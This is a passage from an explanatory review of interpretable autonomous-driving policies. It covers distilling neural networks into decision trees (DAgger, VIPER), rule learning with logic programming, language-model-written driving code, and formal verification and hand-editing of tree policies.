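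Plain copying worked well enough on the single-lane ring, but so did nearly every other method. On the multi-lane ring, the DAgger tree scored far higher than the networks did on average. Some networks apparently trained badly, so the tree may have copied one of the good ones.

In the figure-8, the DAgger tree scored slightly higher than the best directly trained tree, which got 1088.6, although the difference is within the noise. The DAgger tree had 46 parameters and the directly trained tree had 125. So performance alone is not a strong reason to train a tree directly if there is already a good network to copy.

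### Giving costly mistakes more weight

DAgger counts every disagreement between the copy and the network equally, so a copy can score well and still fail at the task. Bastani and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary corridor. The network starts in the middle, goes left, and turns off just before the left end to collect a reward of T. A copy that always goes left disagrees with the network only at the turning, where it goes straight past and earns nothing. If T is 300, its disagreement rate is only one in 300. A copy that always goes right disagrees with the network almost everywhere, but it reaches a different reward worth nearly T.

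Their method, VIPER, adds information about how much each mistake would cost. Many networks trained by reinforcement learning come with an estimate Q(s, a), the total reward to expect from taking action a in situation s and following the network from then on. V(s) is the same estimate for the network's own choice. VIPER gives each recorded situation the weight

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a),

which is the gap between the network's choice and the worst action available.

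On an empty motorway, for example, the value of the network's choice might be 100 and that of the worst action 98, so the weight is 2. Close behind a lorry braking hard, the values might be 80 and 0, so the weight is 80. In each round, VIPER draws a new training set from the records in proportion to these weights, so the lorry record turns up 40 times as often as the motorway one. CART then uses more of the tree's limited number of tests on situations where a mistake would lower the value most.

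In Pong, VIPER needed a decision tree of 769 nodes to play perfectly, about a tenth of the 7,967 that DAgger needed. For a score one point below perfect, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459. *MAVIPER* (2022), which extends the method to several interacting agents, says VIPER has become a popular way to extract trees.

The trees can be too large to read, though. For a simulated running robot, Bastani and colleagues got 96% of the network's reward from a tree with 9,757 nodes. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are not the best available for their size. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that if no tree approximates the network well, the extracted tree will perform poorly.

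VIPER is also awkward to apply to steering, because its weighting requires finding the worst action. That is easy with a short list such as brake, hold and accelerate, but a steering angle can take any value. Kohler and colleagues left the weighting out when they copied networks whose training method produces continuous actions.

The weights make the tree a better driver but may make it a worse description of the network. Changing lanes on an empty motorway has almost no effect on how well the car drives, so VIPER gives little weight to copying those lane changes. The tree may therefore predict them wrongly, and a passenger who had read it would be surprised when the car changed lanes.

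A copy can also have faults that the original lacks. Bastani and colleagues made a 31-node tree for a simplified version of Pong, and it got a perfect score in test games. A formal check then showed that the tree could miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen, a case in which the network did not fail.

### Rounding a soft tree

Converting a soft tree into a hard one, as described earlier, is also a kind of copying. The readable hard tree is an approximation of the trained soft tree, made by editing the soft tree's parameters.

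In the earlier example, a node with weights [2, 1] and b = 1 changed direction because hardening dropped its second input. Someone reading the hardened tree would see only a test of whether the first input is above 0.5, and couldn't tell that the second input had determined the direction in the soft tree.

If both inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the soft node and the readable node favour different branches in a quarter of cases. A tree with 16 leaves applies four tests in each case. If each test had an independent one-in-four chance of producing this disagreement, the two trees would favour the same path only 32% of the time.

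Rounding caused the sharpest drop in lane keeping, but Paleja and colleagues found large losses elsewhere too. It lowered the score of the same kind of soft tree from 1248.0 to 664.5 in the multi-lane ring and from 1033.2 to 322.9 in the figure-8. Unlike DAgger, rounding has no step in which the readable tree drives and the program corrects its mistakes.

Silva, Killian and colleagues had better results with this kind of rounding in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They report that their rounded trees earned up to seven times the reward of a tree trained in batches. Their trees chose from a list of actions, and rounding may do less harm there than in continuous steering. The sevenfold figure also comes from a comparison with a weak batch-trained tree, which is easier to beat than the soft tree before rounding.

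### Matching the actions for the wrong reasons

A copy can choose the same actions as the network for different reasons. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that this can happen even with perfect fidelity. In their example, a model has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that are always equal in the data, and it outputs 1 when x₂ ≥ 0. A summary stating that the model outputs 1 when x₁ ≥ 0 is always right on this data, but it names an input that the model never uses.

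The brake-light network described earlier is a driving example of this. A tree that tests whether the vehicle ahead is slowing can match the network perfectly until a van with broken brake lights appears. More data from vehicles with working lights won't reveal the difference.

Lakkaraju and Bastani also tested whether such summaries mislead people. They built a model to predict which defendants would flee or reoffend if released on bail, and deliberately made it use race and gender. They then built three summaries of the model, each with a fidelity between 97% and 99%. Forty-one law students each saw the model or one of the summaries, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

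Only 9.1% of participants who saw the actual model trusted it, compared with 88% of those who saw a summary that left out race and gender and instead mentioned earlier jail terms and missed court dates. That summary matched the model in 98.2% of cases. The researchers had told participants that the summaries showed correlations, not causes, but the warning apparently had little effect.

Each group had only about ten people, so the exact percentages are imprecise, but the difference is too large to put down to chance. A more important limitation is that Lakkaraju and Bastani designed the summary to mislead, while an engineer who runs CART on a network's choices isn't trying to mislead anyone. But CART splits on whichever input best separates the actions, and when two inputs are nearly interchangeable in the data, it can easily split on the one the network doesn't use.

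### Whether the network or the copy drives

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, concludes that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. She argues that an explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because if it were completely faithful, nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the rest of the time, and the reader generally can't tell when. Engineers also have to troubleshoot two models instead of one.

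Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that a summary can have perfect fidelity, but only on data where the two inputs are equal. Outside that data the summary can fail, so their proof is consistent with Rudin's view.

Rudin also worries about summaries that match a model's outputs but use different inputs. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin thinks COMPAS may depend only on things like age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. A summary can therefore make a model look worse than it is, as well as better.

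Her argument is much stronger when the network keeps driving than when the copy takes over. If the copy drives, its differences from the network can make the car drive worse, but its rules still describe what the car will do. The 16-leaf lane-keeping tree scores 17% less than the network, but anyone who reads it can work out exactly how it will steer for given inputs. Even the plain copy that scored −359.0 would be an accurate description of its own terrible driving. If the network drives and the tree is only kept in a safety file, people who read the tree will be misinformed wherever the two disagree.

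The main reason to keep a summary is that a readable policy may not drive well enough. Rudin argues that simple models usually match complex ones when the inputs are meaningful, structured data, and the copied trees in the driving simulations broadly fit this. She acknowledges that deep learning has major advantages with images, although she thinks some forms of readability are possible there too. She accepts that some high-stakes task might require a complete black box, but says she has not come across one. Driving from cameras seems a plausible candidate.

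A summary can still be useful as a source of hypotheses. If a tree suggests that a network brakes later at night, engineers can test this by running the network on matched day and night scenes. Rudin proposes calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, which would at least stop readers from assuming that the tree shows how the network works.

Lakkaraju and Bastani's study also contains some evidence in favour of summaries. When the summary included race and gender, only 10% of participants trusted the model, almost the same share as among those who saw the model itself. In a small follow-up, six other participants could query the model's behaviour in different ways, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted it.

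The harm from an imperfect summary also depends on how far ahead people use it to predict. If a tree has 99% fidelity on the network's drives, someone who uses it to predict the car's next action from its current situation will be right 99% of the time. Each new prediction starts from where the car really is, so earlier errors don't accumulate. But someone who uses the tree to predict where the car will be in a minute has to apply it 600 times, each time to a situation predicted from the previous steps, so errors can compound just as they do when the copy drives the car.

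## Driving rules written by logic learners and language models

The trees described so far mostly test raw numbers, such as a gap or a speed. People tend to state driving rules in more general terms, such as "don't change lanes if someone is coming up fast behind". Several research groups have built programs that produce rules of this kind and use them to control a car. Because these rules help determine what the car does instead of describing a separate network, they avoid most of Rudin's objections to explanations. But people who read them can still mispredict the car's behaviour, because much of what determines it is not in the written rules.

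### Learning logical rules from labelled examples

Inductive logic programming learns logical rules from examples. The user supplies background facts, a list of conditions that a rule may mention, and examples labelled true or false. A search program then looks for a combination of conditions that holds for all the true examples and none of the false ones.

*Symbolic Imitation Learning* (Sharifi, Yildirim and Fallah, 2025) applies this to motorway driving. The method divides the space around the car into eight sectors, such as front, left and back right. Yes-or-no facts record whether a vehicle occupies each sector, and whether that vehicle is faster than the car, slower, or within 5 km/h of its speed. Two more record whether there is a valid lane to the left and to the right.

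The method learns ten rules, one at a time. One of them covers when a move into the right lane would be fatal. For this rule, the researchers supplied 1,024 synthetic scenarios with human labels, 768 of them fatal and 256 not. The search program, Popper, chooses from 38 candidate conditions and works in a loop:

1. It proposes a rule, such as "fatal if there is a vehicle in front".
2. It tests the rule on the examples. This one covers many scenarios in which moving right would be harmless, so it is too general.
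3. It rules out everything more general, such as "fatal if there is a vehicle in front or behind", and proposes another rule.

If a rule misses some of the fatal scenarios, Popper rules out narrower versions of it instead. After 0.365 seconds, it had a rule that fitted all 1,024 examples. Sharifi and Fallah (2023), in an earlier version of *Symbolic Imitation Learning*, print the clause, which in plain English reads:

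*Changing to the right lane is fatal if there is a vehicle in the right sector or the right lane is not valid.*

All ten rules fitted their examples perfectly, but that is little evidence of how well a car following them would drive. The eight sectors and two lanes supply ten yes-or-no facts, which can combine in 1,024 ways. The examples apparently cover every combination, and three-quarters are labelled "fatal", the same share as if the labeller had applied the rule above. So Popper probably recovered a rule that a person already had in mind. Sharifi and colleagues acknowledge that no independent experts checked the rules.

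They also flipped some labels at random to test how well the method handles mistakes. With 2% of labels flipped, the rule for when to overtake on the right covered only 62% of its positive examples, and they conclude that the method is brittle. But this rule had 32 positive and 992 negative examples, so flipping 2% of the labels turns about 20 negatives into false positives. The correct rule would then cover about 31 of 51 positives, or 61%. Popper may well have found the correct rule, which scored badly only because it was checked against the flipped labels.

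A hand-written program combines the ten rules. It removes fatal lane changes, keeps risky ones only as a last resort, and then applies two rules about which lane is more efficient. If neither applies, the car stays in its lane. Three more rules determine whether the car speeds up to a desired speed, matches the vehicle ahead, or brakes.

The main test used HighD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. A simulated car drove 2,100 m among the recorded vehicles, 100 times in each direction, with several random seeds. The three neural networks learned from recordings in one direction only. The table gives the share of runs without a collision.

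| Method | Training direction | Opposite direction |
|---|---|---|
| Network that predicts one action | 88% | 84% |
| Network that predicts a range of actions | 88% | 86% |
| Network trained until a second network can't tell it from a human | 46% | 36% |
| Learned rules | 100% | 98% |

The rules also produced the highest average speed, 116 km/h. They avoided collisions in 96% of runs on recordings of a Los Angeles freeway with some of the traffic removed. The researchers did not report the networks' results on these recordings.

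These results probably show the value of human knowledge more than that of logic learning. The rules forbid moving into an occupied sector. The networks had to infer this from recordings of people who almost never make such a move, and the first network had over 160,000 examples. The recorded vehicles also can't react to the simulated car. The researchers blame this for some of the freeway collisions, in which other vehicles hit the car from behind.

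### Learning to score trajectories

A car's planner often proposes several trajectories, and a scoring program picks one. *FLoRA* (Xiong, Eappen and Jagannathan, 2025) learns readable rules for the scoring step. In its main tests, a separate planner proposes 15 trajectories, the rules score each one, and the car follows the one with the highest score.

The rules use 63 conditions about the traffic and 20 about the planned trajectory, all designed in advance. Each condition returns a number between −1 and 1. A positive number means the condition is true, and a number further from zero means a clearer case. For "comfortable", the program compares the trajectory's peak acceleration in four directions with four learned thresholds, takes the smallest margin and applies the tanh function to keep the result between −1 and 1. For example, the learned threshold for acceleration to the left is 0.9.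 If a trajectory's leftward acceleration peaks at 1.2 and the other three peaks stay below their thresholds, its comfort value is tanh(0.9 − 1.2) = −0.29, which means it is uncomfortable.

Temporal logic then combines the values. "Always" takes the lowest value over the trajectory, and "eventually" takes the highest. "And" takes the lower of two values, "or" takes the higher, and "not" reverses the sign. "If A, then B" means the same as "not A, or B", so its value is max(−A, B).

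One of the 124 learned rules is *if the time to collision is always safe, the trajectory must always be comfortable*. Suppose a trajectory has a safety value of 0.6 and a comfort value of −0.29. The rule gives max(−0.6, −0.29) = −0.29, so the trajectory breaks it. With the same comfort value but a safety value of −0.4, the rule gives 0.4 and the trajectory passes. Allowing a hard swerve in an emergency makes sense, but the trajectory passes this rule because it is dangerous, so other rules have to reject it if a safer one is available.

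The program learns during training which conditions belong together. Wherever it combines two values, it keeps one weight for "and" and one for "or", converts them into proportions with a softmax, and mixes the two results in those proportions. It keeps similar weights for "always" and "eventually". It then adjusts the weights and thresholds so that human driving from the nuPlan dataset scores highly.

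Training rules only to give human driving a high score would produce useless rules, because a rule that accepts everything gives it a perfect score. The program therefore also tightens the thresholds a little at each step and pushes some junctions towards "and". When Xiong and colleagues switched off either of these, every rule learned in one set of runs was trivial. To print the rules, they keep only the option with the largest weight at each junction and simplify the result.

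They tested the scoring in closed-loop simulation, where the car's actions affect what it meets next. The learned rules scored 0.92 out of 1 when other vehicles followed recordings and 0.93 when they reacted to the car. Rules written by experts scored 0.90 and 0.91, and a neural scorer got 0.79 and 0.81. The learned rules were only slightly better than the expert rules overall, and the expert rules did better in a few types of scenario, such as starting from rest among recorded traffic. The test was easier than real driving because the scorer received the other vehicles' next four seconds of movement from the recordings.

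### Code written by a language model

A language model can write a whole policy as a program. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ADRD*, use OpenAI's o3-mini in three roles:

- The Planner reads a description of the road, some traffic rules and a driving style, and writes tactics in English.
- The Coder turns the tactics into a Python function that picks one of five actions: keep going, speed up, slow down, move left or move right.
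- The Summarizer reads a report after each simulated crash, decides whether the tactics or the code caused it, and writes advice for the next attempt.

One tactic applies when the vehicle ahead is much too close and the gap is shrinking fast. The car looks for room on the left and then on the right, changes lanes if this is safe, and otherwise slows down. Once the revisions end, the finished code drives as a decision tree, without the language model.

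Zeng and colleagues tested the code in the Highway-Env simulator, with one decision per second. They compared it with a network trained by PPO and with DiLu, a system that asks a language model for every decision. The table gives the average safe driving time in seconds over 20 random scenarios.

| Traffic | PPO | DiLu | ADRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, 4 lanes | 10.90 | 23.00 | 25.15 |
| Hard, 5 lanes | 8.60 | 16.00 | 16.75 |
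| Extreme, 6 lanes | 5.50 | 10.10 | 13.55 |

The code seems to drive at least as well as DiLu. But 20 scenarios is a small sample and the researchers give no margins of error, so the difference in the five-lane test could easily be due to chance. The PPO network is probably a weak baseline, since it trained for only 90,000 steps.

The speed difference is much more convincing. DiLu took 12 to 14 seconds per decision, which is too slow for a car that has to decide every second. The finished code took less than a millionth of a second.

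However, the trees can become hard to follow. When the researchers asked for an aggressive style, the tree for light traffic had 49 nodes and a depth of 10. The tree for somewhat denser traffic had 65 nodes and a depth of 34, so a person might have to check dozens of conditions in sequence to work out one action.

### Letting an expert name the causes

The brake-light network described earlier slowed the car for the wrong reason. A rule learner can't make that mistake if its list of conditions leaves out brake lights, so whoever writes the list largely controls which conditions the rules can use.

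In the University of Waterloo doctoral thesis *Autonomous Driving System Rule Learning Using Expert-Defined Causality*, Bouchard (2026) goes further and has an expert state the causes in advance. The expert starts from a requirement, such as not hitting pedestrians, and anticipates ways the car might violate it. For each one, the expert writes template rules that name the cause and the right response. One might be "if a pedestrian is about to step into the car's path, stop".

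The car then drives in a simulator. Each time it violates a requirement, the program uses a matching template to label what the car should have done, and the learner updates the rules. The recorded failures can later help explain why a rule applies, according to a University of Waterloo seminar abstract.

The expert does not fully control the rule, though, because the learner sets the final conditions automatically. It may change them a lot, adding constraints that help the car meet the requirements. Inspectors therefore need to read the finished rule, since the template may no longer describe it.

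Bouchard reports that the learned rules met the requirements better than InterFuser, a neural driving system, including in simulated towns that the learner had not seen. In the last phase, the rules used InterFuser's computer vision, so better vision can't explain the difference. But the official evaluation service had become unavailable, and Bouchard had to generate the test routes, so the result lacks an independent check.

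### What the printed rules leave out

A short condition can hide a calculation that readers would not expect. In Sharifi and colleagues' rules, "the distance ahead is safe" means more than 15 m, whatever the speed. At its desired speed of 110 km/h, the car covers 15 m in half a second. Most drivers would call that gap dangerous, so someone who read only the word "safe" would expect the car to keep much further back. Even a sensibly defined condition can be wrong if the sensors miss a vehicle.

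The actions in these rules also depend on calculations that the rules don't show, so the word "brake" doesn't tell a passenger how hard the car will slow down. When the braking rule applies, a formula sets the deceleration to v²/2D, where v is the car's speed and D is the gap. At 110 km/h and 14 m, the formula gives 33 m/s², over three times what ordinary tyres can manage. The program converts this deceleration into a slightly lower target speed for the next 0.04 seconds, and a separate controller tries to reach it.

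The rules don't cover every situation. Suppose the vehicle ahead is 12 m away and travelling at the same speed as the car. The rule for speeding up applies only when the front sector is empty, the rule for matching speeds only when the distance is safe, and the braking rule only when the vehicle ahead is slower. None of these conditions is met, so the car's behaviour depends on code outside the learned rules.

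Readers can just as easily miss the effect of a default. Sharifi and colleagues explain that the car should overtake on the right when it can't use the left. But the learned rule for moving right requires vehicles in both the left and front-left sectors, and the rule for moving left requires both sectors to be empty. Suppose the car is behind a lorry, the right lane is empty, and another car is alongside on the left with nothing in the front-left sector. A reader would expect the car to move right, but neither rule applies, so by default it stays behind the lorry.

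When rules conflict, a car needs a way to choose between them. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) ranks the rules explicitly, placing avoiding a collision above not crossing a double line. A car following this ranking will cross the line if that is the only way to avoid an obstacle in its lane. If the ranking were reversed, the car would hit the obstacle, even though the text of both rules would be the same.

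Other systems settle conflicts between rules in less visible ways. The planner in *A Rule-Based Behaviour Planner for Autonomous Driving* (Bouchard, Sedwards and Czarnecki, 2024) uses a separate function to pick the most conservative manoeuvre the rules allow. Sharifi and colleagues give priority to rules with more positive training examples, so a reader may need to know how many examples each rule had.

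In FLoRA, the weights can even change whether a trajectory passes. Suppose "the car is in its lane" has the value 0.8 and "the distance is safe" has −0.3, and the rule joins them with a weight of 0.7 on "and", which takes the lower value, and 0.3 on "or", which takes the higher. The printed rule keeps only "and", so its value is −0.3 and the trajectory fails. The blended value is 0.7 × (−0.3) + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.03, so the trajectory passes. Xiong and colleagues describe the network as assigning the scores. If it uses the blended values, the printed rules are only a summary of it, with the same weaknesses as a decision tree copied from a network.

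Fully understanding the scoring would not be enough to predict the car's behaviour, because the rules can choose only from the trajectories the planner proposes. When Xiong and colleagues kept the same rules but cut the number of proposals from 15 to 3, the overall score among recorded traffic fell from 0.92 to 0.81.

Readers of code from a language model may rely on the English tactics or the comments instead of the code itself. But the comment "move left if the lane is safe" could sit above a line that checks only the space ahead in that lane and ignores a car coming up behind. ADRD's designers clearly expect mismatches between tactics and code, since the Summarizer has to identify whether the tactics or the code caused a crash. It responds only to crashes, so a mismatch that hasn't caused one can stay in the program.

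Even when the code matches the tactic, an action may not do what its name suggests in the simulator. In the ADRD tests, "slow down" moves the car to the next lower of five speeds, and the lowest is 20 m/s (72 km/h). If a car already at that speed follows the tactic "otherwise slow down", it will continue towards the vehicle ahead without slowing.

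## Checking and correcting a policy through its rules

People reading a set of rules can easily miss a situation that the rules don't cover, as in the motorway example above. If the policy is a small tree, engineers can use a program to check it against every possible input, including those that never came up in a test drive. This is called formal verification. If the check finds a fault, they can often change one line and run it again. A large network is usually impractical to check this way, and it has no single line that engineers could change to correct a fault.

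### Checking a small tree by hand

Suppose a car uses a decision tree to follow other vehicles. The tree has two inputs: the gap to the vehicle ahead, and the closing speed, which is positive when the gap is shrinking. It has three tests and four leaves.

| Leaf | Closing speed | Gap | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | above 0 | under 20 m | brake |
| B | above 0 | 20 m or more | hold speed |
| C | 0 or below | under 8 m | hold speed |
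| D | 0 or below | 8 m or more | accelerate |

Inequalities bound each leaf's region, and every possible situation falls into exactly one region. Suppose an inspector wants to know whether the car ever accelerates with a gap under 10 m. There are infinitely many such states, so the inspector can't test them all. But only leaf D makes the car accelerate, so the inspector only needs to check whether its region includes any gaps under 10 m. It includes those from 8 m up to 10 m. For example, the car accelerates when it is 9 m behind a lorry travelling at the same speed.

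An engineer can fix this by changing the 8 to a 10. Leaf D then requires a gap of at least 10 m, which proves that the car never accelerates at a gap under 10 m.

Leaves with formulas take slightly more work to check. Suppose that before the fix, leaf D set the acceleration in m/s² to 0.1 × gap − 0.2 × closing speed − 1.2, and that the closing speed can't go below −5 m/s. A linear formula takes its highest value at a corner of the region, here a gap of 10 m and a closing speed of −5 m/s. That value is 0.8 m/s², so the car can accelerate when the gap is just under 10 m if the lorry is pulling away quickly. The inspector may decide that this is fine and that the original question was too strict.

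The same regions show how large a measurement error must be to change the car's action. At a gap of 22 m and a closing speed of 1 m/s, the car holds its speed. The gap reading would have to be more than 2 m too low to make the car brake, but a closing-speed reading 1 m/s too low would make it accelerate.

### The cost of checking trees and networks

Paleja and colleagues show that this last kind of check, for robustness, takes time proportional to nd on a tree with n nodes and d inputs. For a tree with 769 nodes and seven inputs, nd is about 5,400, which is trivial for a computer.

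Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that verifying neural networks is NP-complete. Every known method for such problems can take exponentially longer as the problem grows, in the worst case. A ReLU, a common type of network unit, outputs zero for negative values and passes positive ones on unchanged. A network with two layers of 16 ReLUs can have up to 2³² on/off patterns, about 4.3 billion, and its output follows a different linear formula in each. By comparison, a decision tree with 16 leaves divides its inputs into 16 regions.

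Some verifiers for networks avoid going through every pattern by replacing each unit with simpler upper and lower bounds, which is faster but may fail to prove a property that holds. Even so, when Kohler and colleagues ran a recent verifier on small networks, with layers of at most 16 units, the time rose exponentially with the size of the network.

Bastani and colleagues compared how long it takes to check a tree and a network that play Pong. For each of five game states, they measured how far the inputs could change before the policy chose a different action. Their 769-node tree took just under 2.9 seconds per state. For a network, the verifier Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and hadn't finished the fifth after an hour. Kohler and colleagues caution against reading much into such timings, because the software for trees is very different from the software for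 networks. Reluplex also dates from 2017. But the difference is large, and the network had only seven inputs.

A network that drives from camera images is even harder to check, because the inspector can't easily define the situation to check. When the gap is an input, the inspector can write "a gap under 10 m" as one inequality, but when the input is an image, nobody can list all the images that show such a gap.

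### Checking a whole drive

The proof about leaf D covers single decisions. It doesn't show that the gap will stay above 10 m, and in fact it may not.

Suppose the car decides every half-second and the lorry keeps a constant speed. Each braking step lowers the closing speed by 1 m/s, and each accelerating step raises it by 1 m/s. The car has slowed to the lorry's speed at a gap of 17.5 m, so leaf D makes it accelerate. Half a second later it is closing at 1 m/s, so leaf A makes it brake. By the time the speeds match again, the gap is 17 m. The gap keeps shrinking by half a metre every second, and after 16 seconds the car settles 9.5 m behind the lorry, even though it never accelerated at a gap under 10 m.

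To catch this, a verifier has to follow the car through time for whole regions of states at once. If the gap is between 18 and 22 m and the closing speed is 2 m/s, the tree's 20 m threshold splits the region in two. The lower half brakes and the upper half holds its speed. Half a second later, the lower half has gaps of 17 to 19 m and a closing speed of 1 m/s. The upper half has gaps of 19 to 21 m and is still closing at 2 m/s, so the threshold splits that half again. The verifier repeats these steps and checks whether any piece reaches a forbidden state.

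The number of pieces can grow quickly, because a tree with 16 leaves could in principle cut each piece into 16 at every step, making about a trillion after ten steps. König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, limit the number by dropping any piece that lies inside another with the same action. Their verifier also sometimes replaces a complicated shape with a slightly larger simple one. A "safe" verdict is still a proof, because if the larger shape is safe, so is everything inside it. An "unsafe" verdict may be a false alarm, because the forbidden state may lie in the part the verifier added.

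Engineers can also write the whole drive as one large formula and use a solver to check whether any starting state leads to a forbidden one. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) compares this with checking a few steps at a time. The shorter checks are often easier to solve, but they enlarge the regions of states the car could reach, and the resulting errors build up.

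### What VIPER's trees could be shown to do

Bastani and colleagues designed VIPER, the copying method described earlier, partly to produce trees that a program could verify. They couldn't prove that the Pong tree wins, because they had no equations for how the Atari game moves. They used a toy version instead, in which a wall replaces the opponent.

In this game, a solver found that the researchers' 31-node tree could miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen. The paddle swung back and forth in such cases. The researchers could not tell whether the original network had other faults, but they found two ways to repair the tree. One added a test at the top of the tree that chose a safer action in the problem region, and the other made the paddle slightly longer. They ran the check again after each repair, and it proved that the tree never loses. Each check took less than five seconds.

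Lengthening the paddle changes the game without changing the policy. The equivalent for a car would be fitting better brakes, which is a good repair if it is available.

They also copied a policy that balances a pole on a moving cart. A tree with a single test got the maximum score, and the solver proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays up. But the proof covered only the first ten steps of a 200-step game and used a linear approximation of the physics. In a version where the cart should stay in place, another tree with a perfect score was not stable, meaning it didn't reliably bring the pole back to rest. They had to copy a different controller to get a tree they could prove stable, and the proof held only for small disturbances.

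König and colleagues also found that a high score was a poor guide to what they could prove. They tested trees trained with SYMPOL on the pole task. Among those with near-maximal scores, they couldn't verify any for the full 200 steps, and they verified one for only 27. Some of these trees may still be safe, because the verifier can raise false alarms or run out of memory.

Their method, VESPA, uses the failures for further training. It traces each failure back to earlier states that led to it and starts about half of the new practice runs from those states. It then verifies the changed tree and keeps it only if the result is no worse than before. On the pole task, this raised the average number of verified steps from 63.8 to at least 92.7. In a version of Mountain Car with continuous actions, 53 of 60 runs produced a tree that provably reaches the top of the hill within 200 steps from every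 starting position.

### Unsafe lane changes on a simulated highway

Paleja and colleagues counted dangerous behaviour in simulation but did not publish a proof for any of their driving trees. The simulated car joins Interstate 94 in Michigan from one ramp and has to leave by another as quickly as is safe. They ran each trained policy for ten drives and added up its unsafe lane changes, meaning attempts to move into a lane with too little room ahead or behind, or into a lane that didn't exist.

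| Policy | Parameters | Unsafe lane changes | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, 2 leaves, 1 input per formula | 15 | 14 | 878.7 |
| Tree, 2 leaves, 2 inputs | 23 | 7 | 899.7 |
| Tree, 4 leaves, 1 input | 33 | 30 | 858.6 |
| Tree, 4 leaves, 2 inputs | 49 | 0 | 910.9 |
| Tree, 8 leaves, 1 input | 69 | 9 | 871.8 |
| Small network | 46 | 13 | 907.1 |
| Medium network | 862 | 0 | 901.3 |
| Large network | 71,426 | 3 | 897.1 |

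The 33-parameter tree made 30 unsafe lane changes and the 49-parameter tree made none. Neither had a collision, but this is limited evidence of safety because the simulator brakes hard to prevent real collisions. The researchers instead counted any deceleration above 10 m/s² as a collision, and only the large network had one.

The problem would not have been visible from the reward either. The small network made 13 unsafe lane changes and still earned a higher reward than the medium one, which made none.

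The paper doesn't print the two trees, so it's hard to say whether someone could have spotted the difference by reading them. Both have four leaves, with two tests on the path to each. The formula for changing lanes then uses one more input in the 33-parameter tree and two more in the other, so a lane change depends on at most three of the 19 available inputs in the first tree and four in the second. A safe lane change depends on which of the four lanes the car is in and on the gaps ahead and behind in the next lane. A careful reader could probably have found a leaf in either tree where the car can change lanes without checking the gap behind.

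So someone reading the rules might well have noticed a problem in both trees, but could not have worked out the counts of 30 and 0 that way. Those counts depend on how often the traffic puts the car in a situation where the missing check matters. They also depend on how often the car tries to change lanes, which the paper doesn't report. The better tree may have made the car change lanes carefully, or it may have mostly kept the car in its lane. A reader could have worked out which by looking at when its formulas call for a lane change.

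Ten drives are also too few to show that the better tree is safe. If each drive had a 25% chance of including an unsafe lane change, a set of ten would still include none about 6% of the time.

### Editing a rule by hand

An engineer who finds a fault in a network usually has to collect more examples, retrain it and hope that nothing else gets worse. In a tree, the fault is often in a single threshold or branch. Paleja and colleagues mention editing thresholds as a possible use of their trees but don't test it.

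*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) tested hand edits, though only on Atari games. Its method, INTERPRETER, copies a network into a decision tree and prints the tree as a short Python program. The program receives the positions of objects on the screen, and its conditions can compare the positions of two objects.

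The edit most relevant to driving was in Pong. One of the program's six tests used the opponent's height on the screen where it should have used the ball's. The two heights are 99.9% correlated in normal play, so the mistake made no visible difference there, but it mattered in a modified game where the opponent stands still after returning the ball. The researchers replaced the opponent's height with the ball's, and the program then played well in both versions without retraining. The car that brakes for brake lights makes a similar mistake. If its policy were a tree with "brake lights on" as a test, an engineer could replace that test with one on the closing speed.

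In Seaquest, a submarine is supposed to rescue divers, but the network had learned to shoot enemies, which earned it more points. The researchers added one line at the top of a 32-node program that sends the submarine up when it has a diver. It then rescued at least one diver in 98.5% of cases, up from 18.6%. In Tennis, where no single program matched the network, the researchers made two programs, one for each side of the net, and added a test to choose between them. The combination did better than a single program with as many nodes.

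The Seaquest line also shows the risk of a simple edit. Because it comes before all the other rules, the submarine moves up even if an enemy is in the way. Whether the edit is still worthwhile depends on how often this happens, which the engineer can't tell from the line alone.

An edit can also affect seemingly unrelated parts of a drive, because it changes which situations the car gets into. Suppose passengers in the earlier example complain that the car gets too close to lorries, and an engineer raises the braking threshold in leaves A and B from 20 m to 30 m. The car now slows to the lorry's speed at 27.5 m. But the engineer should have changed leaf D, which still makes the car accelerate and brake from there, so it creeps forward until it is 9.5 m behind the lorry, as before. The only lasting effect of the edit is that the jerky driving goes on for 36 seconds instead of 16.

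For this reason, engineers need to repeat the checks on whole drives after every edit, as Bastani and colleagues did. An edit also has no effect on the car unless the tree drives it, because changing a summary in a safety file doesn't change the network.

Finally, an edit can use only the program's inputs. Kohler and colleagues note that if the inputs in Seaquest leave out the oxygen level, the policy can't take it into account. Likewise, an engineer can't add a rule about ice to a car that has no input for ice.

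### What a proof assumes

A proof about more than one decision needs a model of how things move, and it holds only if the model is right. The toy Pong proof assumes that the ball bounces perfectly and never loses speed. In the lorry example, a verifier could prove that a car starting 17.5 m behind the lorry never gets closer than 9.5 m, as long as the lorry keeps a constant speed. But if the lorry brakes at 6 m/s² from motorway speed when the gap is 9.5 m, the car hits it about two seconds later, because the example lets the car brake at only 2 m/s².

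Even the proof that the car never accelerates when the gap is under 10 m applies only to the gap the tree receives as input, which may differ from the real one. The inspector also has to think of the right questions, and Kohler and colleagues call designing questions that cover every risk an open problem.

Engineers can weaken the assumptions, for instance by letting the lorry brake at any rate up to 6 m/s². A proof would then cover more situations, but the verifier would reject this tree and probably many others that drive well in ordinary traffic. If the model let other vehicles do anything, no policy would pass, since another driver can always run into the car.

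## Making a neural planner decide through named concepts

A neural planner usually contains no single number that represents the gap to the vehicle ahead, a cyclist or a stopped van, so an inspector can't check it as they could a small decision tree.

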